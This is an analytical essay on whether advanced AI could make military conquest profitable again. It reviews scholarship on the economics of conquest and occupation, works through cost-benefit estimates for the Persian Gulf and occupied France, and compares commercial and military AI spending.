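# Whether advanced AI makes conquest profitable again

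## The question, and why many scholars think conquest stopped paying

Conquest means taking and holding another state's territory by force or the threat of force. For most of history, it was an ordinary way for rulers to grow richer, because land produced food and the people who farmed it paid tribute to whoever held it. Since about 1990, a number of scholars have argued that conquering rich countries no longer pays, a view known as the obsolescence-of-conquest thesis. They argue that a rich country's wealth lies mostly in its people's abilities and in firms whose production spans many countries. Most of that wealth can leave or stop being productive after an invasion, so the occupier gains too little to cover the cost of conquest.

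Artificial intelligence has prompted a new argument against the thesis that conquest is no longer profitable. If machines take over the work that skilled people do now, a country's output will depend more on factories, data centers and power plants, which can't be moved out of an invading army's reach.

The argument uses a few terms from the AI industry. Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialized chips, used to train and run AI systems. A fab is a factory that makes computer chips. A data center is a building full of computers, with the electricity and cooling they need. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and whoever controls the file can copy, encrypt or delete it. Because model weights can be sent abroad over a network cable while a fab has to stay in the country, an economy built on AI would contain some of the easiest things to capture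 and some of the hardest. This is one reason the definitions alone don't settle whether conquest would be profitable.

### Why an occupier would find little to take

The National Interest's *The Price of Information* traces the belief that commerce makes war pointless from the early eighteenth century through the free-trader Richard Cobden to Norman Angell, who published *The Great Illusion* in 1910. Those writers were thinking of trade and finance. The later thesis concerns production, particularly in the knowledge economy, where output depends mainly on skills, research and organization, and less on land or raw materials.

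The economist Carl Kaysen made one version of this argument in his 1990 essay "Is War Obsolete?". The political scientist Stephen Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, sets out the reasoning that Kaysen shared with several others. In a knowledge economy, the population controls more of the wealth because it consists largely of what people know and do. Nationalism gives them a motive to withhold it from a foreign ruler, who therefore collects less than he would from farms or mines. Engineers can cause this loss without armed resistance, simply by doing the minimum.

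The conclusion that conquest stopped paying depends on occupiers being unable to frighten people into working properly. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) argues from twentieth-century occupations that ruthless invaders could do this.

Van Evera (1990), in *Primed for Peace*, raised another objection to Kaysen: most of the changes Kaysen listed had been under way for centuries, so they gave little reason to think the world was safer than in 1914 or 1939. Van Evera's own argument rests on a newer development and does not depend on the population resisting. He argued that modern high-technology economies "would wither in captivity" because they need free access to technical and social information, including an uncensored press, foreign publications and travel, personal computers and photocopiers. To keep control, an occupier has to forbid these things, since they also spread subversive ideas,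 but the ban ruins the output that made the country worth taking. Smokestack industry did not need such openness, and Nazi Germany kept production fairly high in occupied France and Czechoslovakia while repressing their people.

Van Evera's main evidence is the Soviet Union, where growth slowed after 1970 and stalled in the 1980s. He blames this partly on police controls that had become incompatible with modern production. The case is suggestive but limited, because central planning could also explain the slowdown and the Soviet government was mostly policing its own citizens. He thought his propositions were sound as deductions but acknowledged that many remained untested.

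In *The Rise of the Virtual State* (1996), Richard Rosecrance emphasized that an army can capture land because it is fixed, while labor, capital and information are mobile and can slip away "like quicksilver" after an attack. When Iraqi forces ransacked the computers of Kuwait City in August 1990, they found that the money in the bank accounts had already been wired abroad, and the exiled Kuwaiti government spent billions of dollars resisting the occupation. Rosecrance also cited figures to show that value had shifted away from land. Commodity prices had fallen by nearly 40 percent relative to manufactured goods since the middle of the century, and the World Bank put human capital, the economic worth of people's skills and education, at 64 percent of the world's wealth. A textbook of the 1930s would have ranked the great powers by their oil, iron ore, coal and bauxite, but Japan had become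 rich with no oil, iron ore or bauxite.

Kuwait is an odd example, though, because its oil fields could not be moved out of an invader's reach as its cash was. Some states still hold wealth that an invader could easily extract, and stronger states mostly leave them alone, so the mobility of skilled people can't be the whole explanation of why conquest declined. *Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz, 2021) examines why these states are left alone.

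Rosecrance also said what conditions would prove him wrong, and they matter more now than they did in 1996. He allowed that territorial rivalry could return if the productive value of land rose relative to financial capital, human capital and information, though he thought this scarcely possible in the twenty-first century. He also said that states have less need to own distant assets when they can count on lasting access to them. A country that can reliably buy chips or oil has little reason to seize the source, but one that fears a cutoff may have more reason to, whatever the value of land.

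Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 seemed to many people to refute these arguments. Erik Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, replied that the economics had not changed. As a country develops, its labor becomes more expensive, and occupation takes a lot of labor, while the basic goods an occupier can extract from a population have tended to get cheaper. Developed states would therefore rather buy resources than steal them, and they fight instead over other countries' policies and governments. Disputes over territory tend to kill the most soldiers, so if rich states have lost interest in land, their wars should be less deadly. Gartzke tested this on three datasets and found that battle deaths fell as development rose, both for the developed states and for their opponents. The result fits the thesis, but battle deaths don't measure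 whether occupation is profitable, and a rich state may avoid land wars because fighting is expensive, even where the territory would be worth having.

### The case that AI reverses this

Kaysen, Van Evera and Rosecrance disagree about what goes wrong for the occupier, but all assume that people produce most of what an occupier would want. Proponents of the rival view dispute that assumption, arguing that if national power rests on a few sites full of machines, a state can take that power by capturing the sites.

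*AGI and War*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a strong state now does better by trading with a weak one than by occupying it, because most of the value of production goes to people, who are hard to control. In the post's account, this changes with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human workers across the economy. Wages fall to the cost of running a machine that does the same work, and resources become expensive by comparison. People then live off their property, which is "easy to steal."

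The post then addresses the objection that a conqueror would destroy a useful trading partner. It imagines a war in which the United States annexes Mexico and kills the entire population. Today, the killing would also destroy most of Mexico's output. In the imagined future, the United States runs more copies of its own AI on the captured resources, and output and trade continue much as before. The example is monstrous, which is part of the point, because it shows how much of the present economic case against conquest depends on the victims being productive.

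If the premise holds, it weakens each version of the thesis. Chips have no national loyalties and cannot leave the country. Van Evera's dilemma also becomes less severe, since an occupier that doesn't need a creative population can censor it with little economic loss. *National Power After AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that algorithms that need large amounts of data may favor authoritarian states, which already keep their people under surveillance.

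Some writers who are not arguing about conquest also support the premise. CSET compares the gradual replacement of human mental labor to the Industrial Revolution, which made access to certain resources, and the industry to exploit them, central to national power. CSET expects AI to change both how states create power and why they use it against one another. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also predicts that importance will shift from people to other factors of production, including factories and data centers as well as money.

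The argument is a good one if wages really do collapse toward the cost of running a machine, but it doesn't show that the shift has gone far enough to make an invasion profitable. The weaker part is the phrase "easy to steal." Unlike a gold bar, a fab or a data center may need suppliers, software and staff that the thief doesn't control, and its owners may wreck it on the way out. *AGI and War* passes over that difficulty, and much of the dispute is about it.

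### Profit, relative power and belief

People who argue about whether conquest pays are often answering different questions. Some ask whether the conqueror ends up richer than it would have been at peace, while others ask whether it ends up stronger compared with its rivals. A third question is what leaders believe, since they can be wrong about both wealth and power.

A conquest can lose money and still make the conqueror stronger relative to its rival. In an invented example, two rival states each have an output of 100. One spends 5 to seize a factory that yields it only 2, ending with 97. The other, which had depended on that factory, falls to 85. The conqueror has lost money but is now about 14 percent larger than its rival. It has also fallen behind a third state that stayed out and still produces 100. Analysts therefore have to distinguish an asset's use value, which is what it produces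 for the state that seizes it, from its denial value, which is what that state gains when a rival loses it. *AGI and War* is about use value, while much of the worry about chips is about denial value.

The scholars behind the thesis did not all use the same measure either. Brooks points out that liberal arguments against conquest usually concern the welfare of consumers and firms, while his own concerns the conqueror's relative power. Van Evera's conclusion was also about power. If controlling an industrial region adds little to a state's strength, a rival's control of it poses little threat, and states can compete less fiercely for such regions. He feared a conqueror who uses each gain to make the next. In *Causes of War*, he calls resources cumulative when controlling them helps a state protect or seize others, and he argues that war becomes more likely the more cumulative resources are.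 A captured chip factory would be cumulative if the conqueror could keep it running and turn its chips into military strength.

Leaders act on their beliefs about whether conquest is profitable, even when those beliefs are wrong. Van Evera finds that highly cumulative resources and easy conquests are rare in modern history, but that governments often imagine them and go to war as a result. Armed forces have encouraged such beliefs. Before 1914, German officers warned that the economy would crumble without new territory, which Van Evera explains as a way to justify bigger budgets. Gartzke treats Vladimir Putin's idea of national greatness as a more recent case, based on a backward-looking view of what land is worth. If he is right, the invasion of Ukraine shows that a leader wanted territory, not that taking it is profitable. Peace between two rich states is equally weak evidence that conquest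 is unprofitable, since they may be deterring each other.

### What depends on the answer

Even a greedy government has a reason to leave its neighbors alone if conquest brings no gain, but that reason disappears if conquest is profitable. Brooks, reporting a point of Liberman's, notes that peace would then depend on military deterrence, the willingness of other states to combine against an aggressor, and the losses and expense of modern war. Another restraint is the norm, dominant since 1945, that states may not change borders by force. Other states back this norm with censure, sanctions and sometimes war.

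Some of these supports are strong. Van Evera thought that nuclear weapons had made conquest among great powers virtually impossible, which is reassuring for states that have them or a reliable ally that does. The norm looks less solid. In the *Boston Review*, Kaysen argued that war would lose its legitimacy only when other ways of settling conflicts were widely recognized, and that the United Nations and the regional associations needed further change before they could provide them. AI might also weaken the norm while increasing the gains from conquest. *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026) argues that a country with an overwhelming lead in productivity would gain less from trade and so have less reason to uphold the rules that protect everyone else.

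Judging between the two views requires an estimate. The first step is to compare what a conqueror gains with what it spends and loses, and with what the same labor and capital would have produced at home. The most disputed number is the extraction rate, the share of a conquered economy's output that the occupier can take, and the evidence for it comes from economies that ran on human work. It makes sense to ask what AI changes only after this first step. Each type of asset then needs its own valuation, because a fab, a data center and an oil field fail in different ways after capture. The estimate must also subtract the expense and losses of taking and holding territory, including those caused by other states' responses. Even a positive result doesn't settle the question, because the conqueror might have done better by buying the same thing, building it, copying it, or destroying it so that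 a rival could not use it.

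## Setting up the sum: what a conqueror gains and what it pays

Conquest uses up labor and capital that could have done something else, so an analyst can price it as one use among others. In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz do this with three quantities:

*profit = benefit − (opportunity cost per asset × number of assets used)*

The benefit is what the conqueror gets from the territory each year. An asset is a unit of labor or capital used to take and hold the territory, such as a soldier or a truck. Its opportunity cost is what it would have produced in civilian use.

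A military budget can leave out this cost. If a government conscripts an engineer and pays her a few dollars a day, the budget records only her pay, but the country also loses the work she would have done. An army of conscripts can be much more expensive than the budget shows, especially in a rich country, where the lost work is worth more.

### Why getting richer cuts both ways

As a country becomes more productive, each soldier costs it more because he would have produced more as a civilian. But it also fights with better equipment, supplies and communications, so it needs fewer soldiers for the same task. The cost of conquest is the number of soldiers multiplied by the cost of each, so higher productivity can raise or lower it.

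Suppose a territory yields 100 a year. A poor state needs 10 units of labor and capital to hold it, each of which would have produced 6 at home, so the conquest costs 60 and earns a profit of 40. In a rich state, each unit would have produced 30. If the rich state's better army can hold the territory with 4 units, the conquest costs 120 and loses 20. If it needs only 2 units, the cost falls to 60 and the profit is 40, the same as the poor state's. Because the rich state is five times as productive, each unit of its army has to be more than five times as effective for the rich state to profit more from conquest than the poor state does.

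In symbols, let *p* be what a unit would produce in civilian use and *m* be its military prowess, meaning the military power it supplies. A conquest that takes an amount *R* of military power requires *R/m* units and costs *R × p/m* in lost civilian output. For a given target, this cost rises when productivity grows faster than prowess and falls when it grows more slowly. If productivity grew by 2 percent a year and prowess by 1 percent, the cost of the same conquest would double in about 70 years.

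Coe and Markowitz argue that the mix of civilian and military research determines which of the two grows faster. They document that since at least 1950 most investment in innovation has gone into civilian technology, and they conclude that economic growth has made conquest less profitable.

This explanation depends on the conqueror's economy, whereas Kaysen, Van Evera and Rosecrance all looked at the target's. An oil field may be as easy to exploit as ever and still not be worth taking for a state whose soldiers could produce more by working at home. That would explain why strong states mostly leave weak oil producers alone.

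Research spending is an indirect measure, though. The argument depends on how much innovation improved firms and armies, while spending measures only what went into it. Military and civilian research also overlap. Bego (2026) points out in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure* that semiconductors, GPS and the internet came partly out of Cold War military contracts. These technologies later raised civilian productivity. Such overlap helps Coe and Markowitz's case, because it means some military research also made soldiers more expensive. Civilian research that made armies much stronger would count against it.

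### Two conquerors and the same oil

Coe and Markowitz tested the argument on the oil and gas of the Persian Gulf, which they regard as a very tempting target. A fairly small workforce can pump the oil, and buyers all over the world want it. If conquest loses money even there, the reason is probably something about the conqueror rather than the target.

They estimated the profit from conquering the Gulf for two states of very different productivity, the United States in 2003 and Iraq in 1990. Neither state ever conquered the whole Gulf, so the estimates use the costs of comparable wars to set limits on what it would have cost. The war the United States began in Iraq in 2003 gives a minimum for the United States, because taking and holding the Gulf's reserves should cost at least as much. Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 gives a maximum for Iraq, because Iran was a far stronger opponent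 than the Gulf monarchies. These limits are enough to show that conquest would lose money for the United States if its gains are below the minimum, and would be profitable for Iraq if its gains are above the maximum. The results below are in billions of dollars a year.

| Conqueror | Benefit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2003 | 82 | at least 198 | loss of at least 116 |
| Iraq, 1990 | 159 | at most 123 | profit of at least 36 |

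The United States would have used only about a fifth as much labor as Iraq, but each unit cost seven times as much, so on these rounded figures its labor bill comes to about 1.4 times Iraq's. Higher productivity reduced the size of the army, as the theory predicts, but raised the cost of each soldier proportionally more. Iraq's opportunity cost was also unusually low. Eight years of war had destroyed much of its capital and used up its foreign reserves, so keeping men in uniform meant losing little civilian output.

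The two benefits also differ, for reasons unrelated to what soldiers cost. If they were swapped, the United States would still have lost at least 39 billion dollars a year, even with Iraq's benefit of 159. Iraq's result would have been uncertain with the American benefit of 82, because its cost could have been as high as 123. The American loss therefore depends less on which benefit is used than Iraq's result does.

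Coe and Markowitz also checked the American result by assuming that the conquest would need only 100,000 troops, and it still lost money. This assumption is generous, because the United States kept more troops than that in Iraq alone for most of the war.

The sums leave out how other states would respond. This doesn't change the result for the United States, since sanctions or a hostile coalition would only add to a cost that already exceeds the benefit. It matters a great deal for Iraq, which a coalition led by the United States drove out of Kuwait early in 1991. The figure of 123 is a maximum for fighting and occupying the Gulf states themselves, and excludes a war with a superpower. The Iraqi calculation shows that the oil was worth more than the labor and capital needed to take it from its owners, but that isn't enough to show that the invasion was a good idea.

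### Three ways conquest could pay again

Coe and Markowitz describe three developments that could make conquest profitable again, and each changes a different part of the formula.

A fall in productivity would make soldiers cheaper, because the people a state sends to war would produce less at home. A state whose economy collapses also keeps its tanks and trained officers for a while. This is a reason to worry about declining powers, but it has little to do with AI unless AI causes the decline.

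The benefit could also rise if the world came to depend on a "new oil", a resource valuable and easy enough to extract that seizing it would cover the cost. In the American case, the benefit would have to grow about 2.4-fold, from 82 to 198, with costs unchanged. People who call chips or computing power the new oil are making this kind of claim, though they often say more about how valuable these resources are than about how easily a conqueror could use them.

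In the last possible case, military prowess grows faster than civilian productivity, so the number of assets needed falls faster than the cost of each one rises. AI could plausibly have this effect, for example through autonomous weapons that replace soldiers. But Coe and Markowitz expect AI to raise civilian productivity more than military prowess, and so to lower the incentive for conquest, because commercial firms drive AI development.

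Their Gulf figures can be used to estimate roughly how large a military advantage would overturn that prediction. If nothing else changed, the United States would break even once the assets needed fell about 2.4-fold. A task that took 240,000 soldiers would have to be done with about 100,000. But AI would presumably also make the civilian economy more productive, which would raise the opportunity cost of each asset. If that cost doubled, the assets needed would have to fall 4.8-fold, to about 50,000 soldiers for the same task. Both reductions are minimums, because the cost of 198 is itself a minimum.

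A gap like that takes time to open. If prowess grew 5 percent a year faster than productivity, the cost of conquest would take about 18 years to fall 2.4-fold. That is slow compared with recent progress in AI, and a sudden advance in weapons could cut the cost by as much far sooner. The calculation also assumes that soldiers would otherwise do valuable civilian work. If AI took over that work, human soldiers would become cheap, even in a rich country, and the doubling in the example would apply only to the machines that a war diverted from other uses.

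### Commercial and military spending on AI

Coe and Markowitz's prediction depends on AI remaining mainly a commercial technology, and by total spending it still is. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) put the expected capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times what it was two years earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) added SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, and put the total at as much as $828 billion. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense, which is not much more.

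The US military budgets far less for AI than the five companies spend on capital. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for fiscal 2026, up from an AI budget of $1.8 billion the year before. The companies' capital spending is about 60 times the 2026 request.

The administration's fiscal 2027 defense request totals $1.45 trillion. The *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) lists $102.5 billion of that for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", several times the entire 2026 request for AI and autonomy. Most of the increase would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that oversees drones and other unmanned systems. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's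 *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). If Congress approved the full request, the commercial total would be only about eight times the military one.

Congress may not approve the funding. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the money for the autonomous warfare group depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. In June, *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that senators in charge of spending doubted that another defense reconciliation bill would pass. Their own bill moves part of the request into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* puts that part at nearly $69 billion, about a fifth of the $350 billion the administration wanted as one-time money. The $69 billion has to cover missile defense and other programs as well as drones.

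Much of the spending on both sides is also the wrong kind for this test. A Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the money for unmanned systems covers procurement, operations, maintenance and training. Buying more of the same drone adds assets to a war without improving them, although replacing old weapons with better ones does raise prowess. Most commercial capital spending likewise goes to buildings and chips. Research budgets for civilian and military AI would be better evidence than either total.

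Even a clean comparison of totals would favor the civilian side, because the civilian economy is much larger. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts its recommended defense budget at 3.22 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion. The five companies' $828 billion is therefore about 2.6 percent of the economy outside defense. The $13.4 billion sought for fiscal 2026 was 1.5 percent of that year's defense request, and the $102.5 billion sought for fiscal 2027 is 7 percent of that year's. As a share of its budget, the military was investing less than the civilian economy in 2026, but under the new request it would invest nearly three times the civilian share.

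The better measure depends on what the money buys. Any number of users can share a research result, so total spending matters most for discoveries. Equipment helps only the factories and army units that receive it, so spending relative to size is a better guide to how fast a sector adopts what others have discovered. Coe and Markowitz's prediction looks safe when judged by total spending, but much less safe when judged by spending relative to size, if Congress funds the administration's plans.

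Private money is also moving toward defense. Bego reports that private defense investment exceeded $48 billion in 2025, with large funding rounds for makers of AI and autonomous drones. In the same year, the largest American technology companies put more than $300 billion, about six times as much, into data centers and other infrastructure. Commercial AI was well ahead in private investment too, but anyone who counts only government budgets will underestimate military investment.

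### Whether commercial AI carries over to war

The division between civilian and military spending matters less if armies can use commercial AI without modification. A language model that summarizes contracts for a law firm can also summarize intelligence reports for a general staff, and the army doesn't have to pay to develop it. A better way to make washing machines, by contrast, does little for an infantry battalion.

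Bego describes AI as a general-purpose technology, whose military innovations may find civilian uses and vice versa. The Pentagon already uses commercial models, including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, on GenAI.mil, a platform it launched in December 2025 to give its 3 million staff access to generative AI. The think tank Brookings counted 254 Defense Department AI contracts in 2022, 657 in 2024 and 1,319 in 2026. Their potential value rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2024.

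How much this changes the profit from conquest depends on how much of the civilian improvement carries over to military prowess. Suppose commercial AI raises civilian productivity by 10 percent. If half of that carries over, prowess rises by 5 percent and the cost of a given conquest still goes up by almost 5 percent. If all of it carries over, productivity and prowess rise together and the cost stays the same. Military research could then lower the cost, even on a small budget. If it raised prowess by another 5 percent, the cost of conquest would fall by about 5 percent.

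Carryover alone doesn't make conquest cheaper unless AI helps armies more than it helps the civilian economy. But it does remove much of the protection that Coe and Markowitz expect from commercial research. Their argument works best for technologies that armies can't easily adapt from civilian use, and AI is easier to adapt than most.

Getting commercial technology into military use still takes effort. Bego notes that since the Cold War, governments have struggled to compete with commercial customers, procurement has been slow and opaque, and much of the public has disliked companies working with the military. Many governments are trying to remove these obstacles, but new ones appear. A dispute over how the US government could use Anthropic's models put the company's role in GenAI.mil in doubt within months of the launch.

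Office work is also a poor guide to combat. In April 2026, Bego warned against overstating how autonomous the drones in Ukraine were. AI mostly helped their pilots lock on to targets and get around Russian jamming, though the technology was developing rapidly. An army that uses AI to write reports faster becomes somewhat more productive, but it may still need nearly as many soldiers to hold a city.

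Commercial AI is also available to the country under attack. Ukraine has defended itself with cheap drones and Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite internet service. In the formula, a stronger defender raises *R*, the military power a conquest requires. If both sides buy similar systems from similar companies, the attacker's prowess can grow quickly without reducing the number of assets it needs. AI helps a conqueror more if the conqueror has models or chips that its target cannot get.

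Nearly all of these spending figures come from the United States, where the commercial side is also largest. A government that directs its technology companies toward military production could get a different balance from a smaller budget. Bego writes that South Korea's government has done this for its own defense by leading the country's large corporations and technology sector into military production. Coe and Markowitz's prediction is therefore weaker as a forecast for all states than for the United States.

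### Time horizon, price and who collects

Analysts who accept the same formula can still reach opposite answers by choosing different inputs. The figures for the Gulf are yearly averages, but fighting usually costs more per year than holding a place that has stopped resisting. Suppose the United States paid 198 billion dollars a year for eight years and then 40 billion a year to keep control, while the benefit stayed at 82 billion a year. It would lose 928 billion during the war and gain 42 billion a year afterward. Ignoring interest, it would recover its losses about 22 years after the war. At an interest rate of 3 percent this would take about 45 years, and at 5 percent it would never happen. Governments could therefore disagree about whether the same war pays because some are more willing to wait for the gains.

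The price of the captured resource matters even more. In 2003 oil sold for about $30 a barrel, and Gulf producers spent around $5 to pump it, leaving a margin of $25. If the benefit rises in proportion to that margin, the United States would need a margin of about $60, or a price of about $65, to cover its minimum cost. Oil averaged nearly $100 in 2008, so an analyst who used that year's price could not be sure that the conquest would lose money. By early 2016 the price had fallen back to around $30, but a garrison would have cost about the same as in 2008. Prices for chips and computing power also move a lot, so a single year's price is an unreliable way to value them.

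The formula treats the conqueror as one actor that receives the benefit and pays the cost. In practice, a ruler may keep much of the revenue from a captured oil field while conscripts and taxpayers bear most of the expense. On the American figures, a ruler who kept the whole 82 billion would profit if he bore less than about 41 percent of the minimum cost, even though his country lost at least 116 billion a year. *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) finds that states living on land rents, the income that comes from owning land, keep a strong economic motive to take territory, even though the profits of conquest have fallen overall.

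## How much an occupier can extract from an advanced economy

An analyst can calculate a conqueror's yearly gain from an oil field using the price of oil, the cost of pumping it and the number of barrels. An industrial country is harder to value, because its output depends on millions of people who may work badly, leave, or need supplies that the occupier can't get. The analyst has to estimate the extraction rate, the share of output an occupier could take. Much of the evidence comes from Liberman's study of five twentieth-century occupations, which Brooks thinks is a poor guide to today's richest countries.

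### Counting what an occupier takes

Germany's occupation of France from 1940 to 1944 shows how to do the count. Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the costs of the occupation. This was far more than the occupation cost, and Germany spent the rest on French weapons and civilian goods. White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, gives the yearly totals, in billions of francs at the prices of the time:

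| Year | Share of GDP paid to Germany | Payments | French GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 19.5% | 82 | 419 |
| 1941 | 36.8% | 144 | 392 |
| 1942 | 36.9% | 157 | 424 |
| 1943 | 55.5% | 274 | 493 |
| 1944 (part) | 27.9% | 206 | 739 |

The 1943 figure, more than half of GDP, overstates how much of a rich country's normal output a conqueror can expect to collect. The French economy was shrinking, which raised the payments' share of GDP. Official GDP also left out much of the black market, which may have reached 15 to 20 percent of GDP. If true output was 20 percent above the official figure, the 1943 share falls to about 46 percent.

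A government thinking about conquest needs to compare its gains with what the target produces in peacetime:

*net extraction rate = (share of peacetime output that survives × share of surviving output taken) − cost of control*

The cost of control is what the occupier spends on garrisons, administrators and subsidies, as a share of peacetime output. Suppose a country produced 100 before the invasion and produces 75 under occupation. An occupier that takes 40 percent of the 75 gets 30, and if it spends 5 on control, its net rate is 25 percent of peacetime output. An analyst who subtracts the cost of the garrison here must leave it out of the costs of conquest to avoid counting it twice.

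White calculates that the French payments, in 1939 prices, totaled 111 percent of one year's prewar GDP. Over slightly more than four years, that is roughly 27 percent a year, about half the share for 1943. Goods the Germans looted, mostly in 1940, raise the total to 147 percent, or about 35 percent a year. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, warn that the official prices used in this conversion probably understate inflation, so the real payments may have been smaller.

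The payments also leave out what Germany gained from French workers in Germany. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* estimates that French prisoners of war and conscripted civilians working for Germany made up about 10 percent of the French labor force. Including their output would raise the extraction rate, though their absence also partly explains why France produced less.

Converting the payments to marks at the official exchange rate understates them by a third. Germany set the rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least 50 percent. At that rate 400 million francs came to 20 million marks, but at a fair rate they were worth about 30 million. Money is useful to an occupier only if there is something to buy. At first the Germans couldn't spend all they received, and in May 1941 they cut the charge to 300 million francs a day. They raised it to 500 million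 after their defeats on the Eastern Front.

Germany needed few troops to control France because Marshal Pétain's government in Vichy cooperated. Vichy also handled most of the collection of payments to Germany. Taxes covered 30 percent, bond sales covered 36 percent, and printing money covered most of the rest. A conqueror that destroyed the local government would have to build its own tax system, so the rate of extraction from France is a poor guide to an occupation without a willing local partner.

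### What Liberman found

Nazi Germany took an average of 33 percent of prewar gross national product (GNP, a measure close to GDP) from six of its conquests, after occupation costs. Van Evera reports this figure from Liberman's book. The six were France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and Bohemia-Moravia, which is most of today's Czech Republic. The rates ranged from 19 percent in Denmark to 44 percent in Belgium and the Netherlands.

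These rates are high even by the standards of governments fighting for survival. Between 1940 and 1943, Germany devoted an average of 52 percent of its own prewar GNP to war production, and Britain 50 percent. The United States reached 67 percent in 1942 and 1943. Relative to economic size, Germany therefore got nearly two-thirds as much from its conquests as from its own economy. Liberman's rule of thumb is that an unwilling vassal is worth about half as much as a committed ally, according to Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996).

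Occupiers did worse in two of the other cases. Germany gained little from Belgium and Luxembourg between 1914 and 1918. France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, in 1923 to collect unpaid reparations, but they gained little in the first phase, when German workers and officials refused to cooperate. Liberman blames both failures on a lack of ruthlessness. He argues that popular opposition defeats invaders when moral, international or economic pressures keep them from using enough coercion.

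Japan profited from its empire between 1910 and 1937, when it began a full-scale war in China that it couldn't finish. It repressed resistance, won over local elites and tied its colonies' economies to its own on terms that generally suited Japanese firms. The case shows that an occupier can profit for decades, but colonial Korea was much poorer than Japan, so it is weak evidence about an advanced economy.

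According to this argument, economic development helps the occupier. A peasant can hide grain and feed his family, but a factory worker in a city needs a wage and a ration card, so an occupier can make him choose between working and starving. Better roads and telephones also help the police find and punish people who resist. Per person, West Europeans contributed far more to the Nazi war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Greeks did, partly because their economies were more productive.

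This account depends heavily on "ruthlessness". Unless an analyst measures it separately from the outcome, for example by arrests, executions or cuts in rations, any failed occupation can look like one that wasn't ruthless enough. A government also can't tell from the evidence in advance how much brutality would be needed, or whether its own soldiers and voters would accept it.

Times Higher Education's reviewer, Alex Danchev, objected that Liberman defined profit too narrowly, leaving out the cost of the invasion and of the coalitions that later destroyed Nazi Germany and imperial Japan. Liberman agreed that conquest usually loses money when those costs are included. The objection is a good one against anyone who simply answers "yes" to his title question. It weakens his figures less, since an extraction rate is only one input to the estimate and the other costs can be subtracted afterward.

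### Why these cases may overstate the rate

Liberman's sample includes only occupations in which the invader won and then held enough territory to try to extract something. Brooks argues that this skews the sample toward countries that were easy to hold, because a population that won't make sacrifices to repel an invader is also less likely to resist an occupier. France fell in six weeks in 1940 and then cooperated. Britain fought on, and Brooks suspects that it would have been much harder to exploit if Germany had invaded.

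Suppose there are five countries of equal size, of which two would yield 35 percent to an occupier and three would yield 5 percent. If conquerors take only the two easy ones, the historical average is 35 percent, although the average for all five is 17 percent. The 35 percent figure is still right for a target that resembles the easy two, but it is too high for one that has shown it will fight.

A country's willingness to resist can change. White contrasts French resignation in 1940 with the spirited resistance the French put up after Prussia defeated their army in 1870. In 1940 most officials and much of the public believed that Germany had already won the war and would dominate Europe for good. An occupier that people expect to leave soon, or to lose, should expect a lower rate of extraction.

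The Soviet empire in Eastern Europe is the only one of the five cases that dates from after World War II, and Brooks thinks it was a loss. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war but very little from its other satellites, and it later subsidized them. RAND, an American research institute, estimated that the whole Soviet empire cost as much as 3 percent of Soviet GNP in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 percent of that, or about 1.9 percent of GNP. In 1988 a report that put the subsidies to Eastern Europe at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov.

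Liberman replied that the satellites spent more on their own armies than they received in subsidies, and that those armies added to Soviet power. Brooks doubts that military spending counts as an economic gain. He also doubts that the armies were much use to the Soviet Union, because it had invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia, Poland had been under martial law, and East German soldiers might have refused to kill West Germans.

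Liberman and Brooks also disagree about whether the cost of keeping Soviet troops in Eastern Europe should count as a cost of controlling the region. The troops intervened on a large scale only three times, which Liberman takes as a sign that they were there mainly to face NATO. Brooks answers that the region may have stayed quiet because the troops were there. If he is right, part of their cost should be counted, and the Soviet Union's loss from controlling the region was larger.

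Brooks has the stronger case on the Soviet bloc, and Liberman said that his conclusions there were not definitive. The bloc's losses show that an occupier may have to pay people to stay quiet, which can make the net extraction rate negative. But an occupier with a better economic system might still have profited, because central planning held back Eastern Europe whoever ruled it.

### How production spread beyond the reach of an invader

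Brooks's broader argument would hold even if nobody resisted. He describes four changes in production since World War II that leave an invader with less to take or less reason to try: the spread of production across countries, the growth of alliances between firms, easier foreign investment, and the shift toward knowledge-based output.

Firms now buy parts from suppliers worldwide, and large companies place each stage of production wherever it works best. By 1989, trade between branches of the same company made up a third of American exports and more than 40 percent of imports. An invader that captured a country with a car industry once got nearly everything it needed to make cars. Today it might get a transmission factory, while the engines and body panels come from countries it doesn't control. It would have to build or convert plants to make the missing parts, or buy them abroad, and earlier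 conquerors didn't need to spend that money.

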